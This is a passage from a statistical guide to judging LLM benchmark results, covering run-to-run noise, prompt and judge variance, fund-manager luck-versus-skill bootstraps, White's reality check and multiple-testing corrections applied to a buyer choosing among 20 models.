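Whether to treat the questions in a subject as a group depends on how far the buyer wants to generalise. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as independent, the models separated clearly. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. Variation between subjects mattered more than variation between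 prompts, even when they cut the number of prompts to 57 to match the number of subjects. Someone choosing a model for a field that the benchmark doesn't cover should use the wider intervals.

The usual 95% interval is unreliable on small benchmarks because it relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent marks follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true scores. At 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true score too rarely, as did intervals based on clustered errors when the questions came in groups.

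The failure is clearest when scores are near 0% or 100%. A model that passes all 20 tasks of a benchmark has a calculated standard error of zero, as if its true score were certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all true scores as equally likely. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For a score of 70% on 500 tasks, it differs from the usual interval by only about 0.2 points, so the buyer's figures still hold. *evalci* calculates Wilson intervals and standard errors for grouped tasks.

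### How much scores change when a model runs again

Several teams have run the same system repeatedly on reasoning and agent benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested small reasoning models on maths competitions. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) covers program optimisation, *AgentLens* (2026) covers coding agents, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer. *AgentSWE* (2026) repeats five agent benchmarks.

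| Source | Benchmark | Runs | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 10 | 0.7–1.8 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2024, 30 questions (one small model) | 10 | 4.8 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | MATH500, 500 questions (same model) | 3 | 0.3 |
| *Accelerate Bench* | Eight agents | 3 | 0.6–3.9 |
| *AgentLens* | 32 test cases (one model) | 5 | 0.9 |
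| *cua-speedrun* | OSWorld, 50 tasks (GPT-6 Astra) | 5 | 1.8 |
| *AgentSWE* | Five agent benchmarks | 4–5 | 4.5–20.8 |

These figures leave out data noise, so they understate the uncertainty about performance on new tasks. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on 42 of its 50 tasks in all five runs, and never earned it on six others. Its score of about 91%, which includes partial credit, hardly changed between runs. For a new set of 50 tasks, however, the standard error could be as high as the 4 points given by the pass/fail formula. As agents become more consistent, the spread between reruns will become less useful for estimating how they would do on other tasks.

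The largest figures should be read with caution. Hochlehnert and colleagues summarise the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points, but independent pass/fail answers to 30 questions cannot produce one above 9.1. The 15 is probably a range across runs rather than a standard deviation. *AgentSWE* reports 14.5 points for Terminal-Bench, which independent pass/fail tasks could produce only if there were fewer than a dozen of them. Either the test was that small or something caused many tasks to fail together.

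Even moderate noise can make published gains unreliable. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested small models that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning, most showed no significant gain over their base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. DeepScaleR was the one clear exception. But noise of this size doesn't always reorder a whole ranking. In *Accelerate Bench*, the same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds, and only neighbouring agents in between changed places.

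Bjarnason and colleagues calculate in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. These figures are based on a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, which leaves out data noise, so they apply only to claims about the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The training seed is a separate source of variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. The scores differed by more than any change to the data or training recipe had produced. A researcher who claims that a recipe is better has to account for this variation, but a buyer doesn't, because each seed produces a different model and the buyer gets only one of them.

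### Prompts, judges and infrastructure

The wording of a prompt usually matters less than the most quoted figures suggest. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report a range of 38.2% to 99.2% for the model Phi-4 on school maths problems. But the lower figure is the share of problems the model got right in every one of roughly 20 versions, and the upper figure is the share it got right in at least one, so no single wording would produce either score.

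Typing and spacing errors in a prompt lower scores more than rewording does. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning. The worst type of error lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points on average, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. A single alteration changed the order of the models in 63% of cases. *Brittlebench* ran each version only once, so some of those changes may be ordinary prediction noise.

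Automated judges, language models that mark other models' answers, can add more noise than the prompts. Messing had three judges mark 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The prompt's wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error. Rewording a judge's instructions can also change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used four models and five wordings. On a question-answering test, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, although rankings on other tasks were steadier.

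An agent's score also depends on the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. The gain was within the noise up to three times the recommended resources. Beyond that, the model could use heavier software and solve more tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched.

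Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one small model's score on the 30-question AIME vary by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Technical problems can also change which tasks are run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A model's score on the full set could vary by as much as 4.6 points, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved.

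Adding tasks doesn't shrink these errors, because one prompt, judge or server setup affects every task in the run. Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals on Arena data contained the right answer less often as the number of votes grew, because the intervals narrowed around a figure that still depended on the choice of judge and prompt. Testing all models under identical conditions removes the part of the effect they share, but the rest adds to the paired error. If the choice of prompt moved each shortlisted model's score independently by about 1 point, the error of a difference would rise from 2.05 to √(2.05² + 1² + 1²), or about 2.5 points. Averaging over several prompts would reduce this added error.

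## Testing whether chance alone could produce the top score

A buyer who has counted the attempts and measured the noise in each score can work out how high the best score would be if all the models were equally good. If the actual top score is well above that level, luck alone is a poor explanation for it.

### How high the best of several equal models would score

Suppose K equally good models have independent chance errors that follow a bell curve. Measured in standard errors, one model's error falls below z with probability Φ(z), the area under the curve to the left of z. All K errors fall below z with probability Φ(z)^K, so

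P(largest error ≥ z) = 1 − Φ(z)^K

With 20 models, the largest error is at least 1 standard error 97% of the time and at least 3 standard errors 2.7% of the time. Its average, called the **expected maximum**, is 1.87 standard errors. The same figure describes the lead of the best of 20 independent attempts.

People often estimate the expected maximum with a shortcut, √(2 ln K), which is far too high when K is small. As Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out, it gives 1.67 for four candidates instead of 1.03. A more accurate approximation comes from work on overfitted investment strategies by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*:

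(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ke))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

| Models | Expected maximum | √(2 ln K) | Bailey and colleagues' approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.26 |

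Even for 1,000 models, the shortcut's estimate is 15% too high. A buyer who relied on it would overestimate the effect of luck and might dismiss a real lead.

As with near-copies, only the luck that models don't share can put one ahead of the others. Hu and Tang measured how much of the noise is shared when a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, they compared four rewrites with the current instruction on the same tasks. If the current instruction had been unlucky, all four rewrites looked better than they were, but this didn't help any of them beat the other three. The errors that separated the rewrites made up 44% to 60% of the variance. This share would be half if all five versions were equally similar to one another.

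### The result for the 20 models

With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' marks, the unshared luck in each of the buyer's 20 scores is typically 1.45 points. If all 20 were equally good, the best would score about

70.0 + 1.87 × 1.45 = 72.7

Model A scored 74.6, which is 4.6 points above the group average, or 3.17 times the unshared error. By the formula above, the best of 20 equal models would do at least that well about 1.5% of the time. If the buyer had singled out model A before seeing any scores, instead of choosing the best of 20, the chance would have been about 0.08%, roughly one-twentieth as high.

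The 1.5% is slightly too high, because A's own luck also raised the group average. Correcting for this lowers it to about 1.1%. Either way, the buyer can reject the hypothesis that all 20 models are equally good.

How often chance alone would produce the top score depends heavily on the correlation between the models' luck. If the correlation were 0.3, chance would produce a top score of at least 74.6 about 7% of the time. If it were zero, the top score would average 73.8 and would reach at least 74.6 22% of the time. A buyer who knows only the 20 scores and the number of tasks therefore can't run this test properly, because measuring the correlation requires each model's task-by-task results.

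The test also has limited power. The top score has to reach about 74.1 to be significant at the 5% level. If one model were truly 3 points better than 19 equal rivals, the test would detect a difference only about one time in four.

### How fund researchers simulated luck

The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, are equally large and are equally correlated. Fund returns don't meet these conditions. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, rejected the bell curve for about half of the funds they examined. Some funds also take far more risk than others. They therefore used the bootstrap to simulate an industry with the same funds but no skill:

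1. For each fund, run the regression that estimates its alpha, and save the slopes and the monthly leftovers, the part of each return that the regression doesn't explain.
2. Set the fund's alpha to zero.
3. Draw leftovers at random from the fund's own record, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original record.
4. Add them to the returns that the slopes predict from the actual market history. This gives an artificial record for a fund with no skill.
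5. Run the regression again on the artificial record. The new alpha is usually not zero, and any difference from zero is luck.
6. Do the same for every fund, rank the results, and repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times.

The researchers then compared the best real fund with the best fund in each of the 1,000 simulated industries, the second best with the second best, and so on. They mostly compared t-statistics, which are alphas divided by their standard errors. A fund with a short life or a risky portfolio can easily have an extreme alpha by chance, but its standard error is also large, so its t-statistic is less extreme.

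The study covered 1,788 American share funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. Luck alone would have given 9 of them an estimated alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 had one. Kosowski and colleagues concluded that a sizeable minority of managers could pick shares well enough to more than cover their costs. The evidence was stronger for funds that invest in growing companies than for those that aim for income, and it weakened after 1990.

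Fama and French made one important change by using the same randomly drawn months for every fund and for the market. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, then drew 273 months at random. If March 1990 came up twice in a simulation, it came up twice for all the funds that existed then. They repeated this 10,000 times for 3,156 funds, with data from 1984 to 2006.

They found little sign of skill after costs. The fund at the 95th percentile had a t-statistic of 1.53, while simulations of luck alone averaged 1.72. At the 99th percentile, the real figure was 2.40 and the simulated one 2.52. Before fund expenses, the best funds looked better than luck, with a 99th percentile of 3.01 against 2.52. So some managers probably had skill, but few had enough to leave their investors better off.

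### Why the two studies disagreed

Fama and French also reran their simulation with the other study's rules and period, which shows how much each difference mattered. The table gives the share of luck-only simulations in which the 95th percentile fell below the real 95th percentile, using returns after costs. A share near 100% suggests skill.

| Simulation | Share below the real figure |
|---|---|
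| Kosowski and colleagues' original, 1975–2002 | More than 99% |
| The same months drawn for all funds | 82% |
| Fama and French's rules for including funds as well | 68% |
| Fama and French's period, 1984–2006, as well | 24% |

Drawing the same months for all funds was enough to reduce the evidence from overwhelming to weak. Funds that hold similar shares have good and bad luck together, so a lucky period raises the whole upper end of the ranking. If a simulation draws months separately for each fund, the luck of thousands of funds largely averages out, and the 95th percentile barely changes from one run to the next. The real 95th percentile then looks extraordinary even when it reflects good luck that many funds shared.

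Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, ran both versions on the same British funds over the same 129 months, so that any difference in results came from the method. Drawing separately for each fund gave narrower ranges of results that luck could produce. Before management fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck with separate draws, and all of them failed with shared months.

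But the change of period mattered even more than the shared months. Fama and French suggest that skilled managers may have lost their advantage or moved to hedge funds, or that errors in the older data may have made the early results look better than they were. Resampling can't show which of these explanations is right.

Harvey and Liu tested both simulations on artificial data in which they had decided which funds were skilled, and found neither reliable. When no fund was skilled, a test at the 5% level should have found skill only 5% of the time. Kosowski and colleagues' method found it 8.5% of the time when Harvey and Liu looked only at the top fund, and up to 23.2% of the time when they looked at the 90th percentile. This was partly because the method separated each fund's leftovers from the same month's market conditions. Versions that drew leftovers for all funds together but still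 separated them from the market also found skill too often, though usually by a smaller margin.

Fama and French's method had the opposite fault. They included funds with as few as eight months of returns. When a simulation draws months from the whole period, a fund with a 23-month record may end up with anywhere from 11 to about 42. Fama and French expected the shortfalls and surpluses to cancel out, but Harvey and Liu found that they don't. Extra months hardly change the spread of a fund's t-statistics, while too few months can produce enormous ones by chance. The simulated industries therefore included some funds with very high t-statistics based on very few months of returns, and real funds could hardly match those t-statistics.

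As a result, the method missed real skill. When Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the artificial funds a substantial alpha, the test detected skill at most 15% of the time, even at the lenient 10% significance level. Requiring 60 months of returns raised the detection rate for the top fund from 5.6% to 22.4%. The rate was still low because the luckiest of the many unskilled funds do almost as well as the best of the few skilled ones.

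Harvey and Liu recommend keeping the shared months but leaving out funds with fewer than 60 months of returns. Alternatively, researchers can keep funds with at least 12 months and discard simulated t-statistics that are implausible for the fund. This second method removed only about 15 of 2,876 funds from each simulation on average. With either correction, the evidence for skill is stronger than in one of the original studies and weaker than in the other.

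### Redrawing tasks instead of months

The same simulation works for models if tasks replace months. The buyer starts with a table that has a row for each of the 500 tasks, a column for each of the 20 models, and a mark in each cell.

1. Subtract each model's lead over the group average from all of its marks. Model A leads by 4.6 points, so its passes become 0.954 and its fails −0.046. Every model now averages 70.0.
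2. Draw 500 rows at random, with replacement, keeping each row whole.
3. Recalculate the 20 scores and record how far the best is above their average.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.
5. Count how often the best simulated lead is at least 4.6 points. That share is the p-value.

If the marks have the correlation assumed here, the simulation's p-value should be close to the one from the formula. Unlike the formula, the simulation handles families of near-copies without an estimate of the correlation, because two models that pass and fail the same tasks will also do so in every redraw.

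Keeping the rows whole matters as much for models as for funds, although the error can go the other way. If the buyer drew tasks separately for each model, the simulation would treat luck the models share as if it could create a gap between them. The p-value for A's lead would rise from about 1.5% to 22%, and the buyer would miss a real difference. The buyer should also keep repeated runs of a task in the same row, and draw tasks about the same passage or code repository as a group.

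Gaps in the table cause the same trouble as short fund histories. Suppose a model crashed on most tasks and has results for only 10, of which it passed 9. In about a third of the redraws that contain 10 of its results, all 10 will be passes, which makes its calculated standard error zero and its t-statistic infinite. The simplest fix is to run the missing tasks. Otherwise the buyer should set a minimum number of results and leave out models with fewer. Counting the missing tasks as fails is reasonable only if a crash would also be a failure in normal use.

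The buyer can also follow the fund researchers in looking beyond the top place.

| Rank | Average score if all 20 were equal | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7 | 74.6 (A) |
| 2 | 72.0 | 74.0 (B) |
| 3 | 71.6 | 72.4 (C) |
| 10 | 70.1 | 70.0 (J) |
| 18 | 68.4 | 67.8 (R) |
| 19 | 68.0 | 67.0 (S) |
| 20 | 67.3 | 65.8 (T) |

The scores are more spread out at both ends than luck would make them. Model B's score is even harder to explain by luck than Model A's, since two or more of 20 equal models would reach 74.0 only about once in 650 tries. But the buyer shouldn't quote that figure as the result of the test, because looking through all the ranks and reporting the most striking one is another form of selection. The buyer has to decide which rank to test before seeing the scores.

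The table also shows why the test can't identify the best model. The test rules out that all 20 models are equal, but many other possibilities remain. For example, if A and B both had a true score of 73 and the other 18 were a few points worse, the top scores could easily look like these, and chance would decide whether A or B came first.

### Comparing the best of many with a model already in use

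A company that already uses a model has a narrower question, which is whether any candidate is better than the current model or the best candidate only looks better because there were so many. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, devised a test for this. Its null hypothesis is that even the best candidate is no better than the benchmark, here the current model.

For each task, the company subtracts the current model's mark from each candidate's mark, then averages the differences to get each candidate's lead. It then redraws whole tasks many times. In each redraw, it subtracts every candidate's original lead from its new one, which leaves only luck, and records the largest result. The p-value is the share of redraws whose largest result is at least as big as the best real lead. White drew blocks of consecutive days because market returns on neighbouring days may be related,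 but independent tasks don't need blocks.

White tried the reality check on forecasts of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. White took 29 indicators of the kind traders use and built a forecasting model from every possible set of three, which made 3,654 models. The benchmark predicted the average return. Over 758 trading days, the best model's errors were slightly smaller than the benchmark's. Tested as if it were the only model, it had a p-value of 0.11, which some readers might see as weak evidence. The reality check gave a p-value of 0.37, so a search of this size would often produce such a result even if every model were useless.

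Suppose the buyer's current model scored 70.0 on the same 500 tasks, 4.6 points below A, and shares as much luck with the candidates as they share with one another. The p-value for A's lead would be about 1.2% if A were the only candidate, but it is about 12% because A is the best of 20.

That is much higher than the 1.5% from the comparison with the group average, although the lead is the same size. Averaging 20 models cancels most of their separate luck, but the current model's score comes from a single run. If that run was unlucky, all 20 candidates look better against it than they should. So the buyer has good evidence that the candidates differ from one another, but only weak evidence that any of them beats the current model. Running the current model five times would lower the p-value to about 5% if its average stayed at 70.0 and prediction noise were the larger part of the error, as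 in most of Wang's comparisons.

White's test also lets a researcher add a new model without everyone else's task-by-task marks, which would suit public leaderboards. From the earlier models' results, the researcher needs only the best lead so far, the largest result from each redraw and the list of redrawn tasks. A leaderboard operator could publish these and update the p-value with each new entry, although the count would still omit private attempts.

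### Why hopeless candidates weaken the test

The reality check assumes the worst case, in which every candidate is exactly as good as the benchmark. *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses* (Hansen, 2003) showed that this assumption makes the test sensitive to poor and irrelevant models. Suppose someone adds 80 models that score around 40 to the buyer's list. None of them could plausibly be the best, but the test treats all 100 as potential winners. If their marks were about as noisy as the others', the p-value for A's lead would rise from 12% to about 27%. A developer could hide a real difference by padding the comparison with weak models.

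Hansen's refinement drops the worst-case assumption that a model equals the benchmark when the data clearly contradict it. A model that scored 30 points below the benchmark is almost certainly worse, so the simulation no longer gives it a realistic chance of winning. Hansen also advises dividing each lead by its standard error. Otherwise, a candidate with very noisy results can produce most of the largest leads in the simulation and hide a smaller but more reliable lead. For leaderboards, this matters most when some models have attempted fewer tasks than others.

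Hansen published a fuller version in 2005 as a test for "superior predictive ability", the name most software uses for it. *References*, in the documentation for the Python package arch, lists both White's earlier paper and Hansen's among the sources for the package's code.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Investors often judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of government bills divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A researcher can test hundreds of strategies on past prices and report only the one with the highest ratio. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects for this selection and for returns that don't follow a bell curve.

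Their method replaces zero with a higher hurdle, the best ratio the researcher could expect from the same number of worthless strategies. The hurdle is the expected maximum multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratios across the strategies tried. If many strategies are similar, the researcher uses an effective number of trials instead of the full count. The deflated ratio is the estimated probability that the winner's true Sharpe ratio is above zero after this correction, given the length of its record and the shape of its returns.

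The method needs only a few summary figures, so it is useful when nobody has kept the full results of every trial. But it can be too strict when the models really differ. The buyer's 20 scores have a standard deviation of 2.19 points, which would put the hurdle at 70.0 + 1.87 × 2.19, or about 74.1. Model A clears it by only half a point, well within its error, so it would fail the test. But unshared luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only 1.45 points. The actual spread is wider because some of the models probably are better than others, and the method treats those real differences as luck. A buyer who has the task-by-task marks would do better to measure the luck directly from them.

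## Estimating how many apparent improvements are false

A test of the top score can show that luck doesn't explain everything, but a buyer with 20 models or a team with 300 prompts often has several apparent improvements and must decide which to believe. The significance level is not the share of those improvements that are false. *Robust Mutual Fund Selection with False Discovery Rate Control* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 100 funds, 10 of which have real skill. A test at the 5% level picks four or five of the other 90 by mistake, so even if it finds all ten skilled funds, nearly a third of its picks are lucky. If it finds only five of the ten, the lucky share is close to half.

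Procedures that limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of accepting even one false improvement, suit a buyer who is about to sign a long contract. A team that will retest its picks is better served by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted improvements that are false.

### Avoiding any false claim

The simplest procedure, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, a p-value must be at or below 0.0025 to count as significant. Each comparison then has at most a 0.25% chance of producing a false claim, so the chance of at least one false claim among the 20 is at most 5%, however the comparisons are related.

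Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never accepts fewer claims. For m comparisons at significance level α:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Accept every claim before that point and none after it.

The limit can rise after each acceptance because either the accepted claim was true, which leaves one fewer comparison that could produce a false claim, or it was false and the error has already happened.

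The choice between the two procedures can change a decision. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a test of seven candidate rules for language-model evaluation, in which the weakest rule had a p-value of 0.0397. It failed under Bonferroni's procedure, where the limit was 0.05/7, or 0.0071. Under Holm's procedure, its limit was 0.05 because the other six rules had already passed, so it passed as well.

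Tukey's test compares every model with every other. No two models can be further apart than the highest and lowest scorers, so one limit on that largest gap covers every pair. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) gives the distribution of the largest gap, known as the studentized range, when all the models are equally good. For 20 such models, the largest gap exceeds 5.01 times the unshared error only 5% of the time. The unshared error in the buyer's scores is 1.45 points, so two of the 20 models have to be about 7.3 points apart before the buyer can call them different.

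All these procedures require the correct number of comparisons. Ranking 20 models involves 190 pairs, even if the report mentions only the 19 gaps between neighbours. *evalci*'s example with nine models corrects for all 36 pairs, although it highlights only eight. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows either count, provided the researcher chooses before seeing any p-values.

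### Six models and 15 pairs

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with questions in 14 subjects. The best model scored 29.1% and the worst 23.8%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly at the 5% level before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. A single test of whether all six models were equal gave a p-value of about 0.0005, so some real differences almost certainly existed.

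One of the three surviving pairs narrowly missed significance when Mandujano Reyes reanalysed the data with a statistical model that allowed for differences between subjects and questions. Its p-value was 0.0034, against a limit of 0.0033. Whether one AI model counted as better than the other therefore depended on the choice between two reasonable analyses of the same answers.

Mandujano Reyes also ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Without correction, the six pairwise tests produced at least one false claim in 19.2% of the simulations. Six independent tests would have done so in about 26%. The simulated rate is lower because a lucky model looks better than all three of its rivals at once, so false claims tend to fall in the same simulations. Bonferroni's correction reduced the rate to 4.2%.

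### Limiting the share of false claims

The usual procedure for limiting the false discovery rate, by Benjamini and Hochberg, starts from the share of false claims the team will tolerate, q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the second smallest with 2q/m, the third with 3q/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit. Accept that claim and every claim with a smaller p-value.

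If all m candidates were equal to the baseline, about m × p of them would have a p-value of p or less by luck. If k candidates have a p-value that low, the estimated share that did so by luck is m × p/k. With these limits, the procedure accepts the longest list for which this estimate is at most q.

With independent tests, the false discovery rate equals the target rate q multiplied by the share of candidates that are truly equal to the baseline, as *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) explains. If half the candidates really differ from the baseline, a team that sets q at 10% gets a false discovery rate of 5%.

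The next table compares the procedures on all 190 pairs of the buyer's 20 models, using the 5% level and a standard error of 2.05 points for each difference.

| Procedure | Smallest gap accepted (points) | Pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.2 | 36 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 6.4 | 7 |
| Bonferroni, Holm or Tukey | 7.6 | 3 |

If all 20 models were equal, the uncorrected tests would still find a significant difference in nine or ten pairs on average. The three pairs that remain significant under the strictest procedures are A over S, A over T and B over T.

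### Does any of the 20 beat the current model?

The buyer mainly wants to know whether any candidate is better than the model now in use, which scored 70.0 on the same tasks. Answering this takes 20 one-sided tests, which check only for improvements.

| Model | Lead (points) | p-value | Holm's limit at 5% | Benjamini–Hochberg limit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 0.012 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
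| B | 4.0 | 0.025 | 0.0026 | 0.010 |
| C | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.0028 | 0.015 |
| D | 1.8 | 0.19 | 0.0029 | 0.020 |

Models A and B both pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level. But if all 20 models were only as good as the current one, we would still expect one false pass (20 × 0.05), so at least one of the two could easily have passed by luck. Holm's procedure accepts neither model. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% also accepts neither, because none of the 20 p-values is within its limit. The buyer would have to tolerate a false discovery rate of about 25% to accept A or B.

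This is consistent with the earlier finding that the 20 models are not all equally good. Hemerik points out that the hypothesis that everything is equal is easier to reject than any single part of it, because one real difference anywhere makes it false. The data can therefore show that differences exist without showing where they all are. Here they locate a few, between the top and the bottom of the table. Model A is 7.6 points above S but only 4.6 above the current model, so the buyer can be fairly sure that A is better than S, but not that replacing the current model would bring any improvement.

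### Comparisons that share tasks or a baseline

All 20 leads depend on the same run of the current model, so false passes tend to occur together. If all the models are equally capable, the average number of false passes is still one. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed for the shortlist, about two thirds of evaluations would produce no false passes, and the remaining third would produce about three on average. Two or more candidates would pass by luck in one evaluation in five. Passes by both A and B are therefore weaker evidence than two independent successes would be.

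This clustering doesn't undermine the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee. According to *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026), the guarantee covers one-sided tests as long as no correlation involving a true null hypothesis is negative. Leads over a shared baseline normally meet this condition, but comparisons between all pairs do not, because luck that raises A's lead over B also lowers C's lead over A.

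The guarantee can fail for two-sided tests, which look for differences in either direction, when their errors are correlated, even if those errors follow a bell curve. Statisticians long believed otherwise, until *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) gave a counterexample. In that example, the false discovery rate slightly exceeds the guaranteed 1%, reaching about 1.16% with a very large number of tests, according to *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026).

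The larger practical problem is that the rate is an average over many possible data sets. When Sun studied large sets of weakly correlated tests, with typical correlations of about 0.1, the average share of false claims changed by only about 1% of its usual value, but the share in a single data set had a standard deviation of about 60% of that value. A team that aims for 10% could easily end up with 4% or 16% on a particular benchmark, with no direct way to tell which.

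A stricter version of the procedure, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, is valid under any dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.6 for 20 comparisons and 5.8 for 190. At the 5% level it would accept only two of the buyer's 190 pairs, fewer than Holm's procedure, even though Holm's is designed to avoid any false claims at all. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (Fithian and Lei, 2020) sets less strict limits when researchers know how the tests depend on one another. A buyer with task-by-task marks can also redraw whole tasks, as White's test does, to preserve the dependence between models.

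No correction can fix p-values that are wrong. *Tacet* (2026), which compares five corrections on a leaderboard, concludes that how the analyst interprets the test's design matters more than which correction they choose. For example, if groups of related tasks raised the error of a difference from 2.05 to 3.0 points, neither A nor B would pass even the uncorrected test against the current model.

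### Counting the candidates that are truly equal

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects which claims to accept. A related method uses the large p-values to estimate how many candidates are truly equal to the baseline, and from that, how many apparent improvements are due to luck.

For a candidate that is truly equal to the baseline, a two-sided p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A candidate that is much better or much worse nearly always has a p-value close to 0. Most of the p-values above some threshold λ, such as 0.5, therefore come from equal candidates. Because equal candidates also spread evenly over the range below λ, the estimated share of equal candidates is

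π₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ))

Suppose a team compares 300 prompts with its current one, and 135 of the p-values are above 0.5. If none of the prompts made a difference, about 150 would be, so the estimated share that make no difference is 135/150, or 90%, which is about 270 prompts. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, 2.5% of those 270, or about seven, will look significantly better by luck. If 20 prompts look significantly better in all, about a third of them are probably false improvements.

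The team can repeat the calculation at the stricter 1% level, where luck should produce only one or two apparent winners. If 12 prompts still qualify, nearly nine in ten of them are probably real.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, who introduced this method to research on mutual funds, warn that it doesn't work with one-sided p-values. In a one-sided test, candidates that are worse than the baseline get p-values near 1, so the method would count them as equal to the baseline.

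The method also needs many candidates. Nine of the buyer's 20 models have two-sided p-values above 0.5 against the current model, which gives an estimate of 90%. But the same nine are also above 0.6, and using that threshold gives an impossible estimate of 112%.

### Three quarters of funds with zero alpha

Barras and colleagues studied 2,076 funds, enough for a much steadier estimate. They divided the funds into three groups by their true alpha after costs. Skilled funds have a positive alpha, unskilled funds have a negative alpha, and zero-alpha funds have managers who pick shares just well enough to cover their costs.

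The researchers first calculated a two-sided p-value for each fund and used the large p-values to estimate the share of funds with zero alpha. They then counted the funds with significantly positive alphas and subtracted the number expected from luck. In their illustration, 75% of funds have zero alpha, and 5.6% of all funds have a significantly positive estimate at the 10% level. Luck gives 10% of the zero-alpha funds a significant estimate, and half of those estimates are positive, so lucky funds make up 75% × 5%, or 3.75%, of all funds. The remaining 1.85% are skilled, which means that about two out of three funds with significantly positive estimates are lucky. To estimate the total number of skilled funds, the researchers used a much more lenient significance level, so that they would miss few skilled funds.

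| Group | Share of funds, 1975–2006 |
|---|---|
| Zero-alpha | 75.4% |
| Unskilled | 24.0% |
| Skilled | 0.6% |

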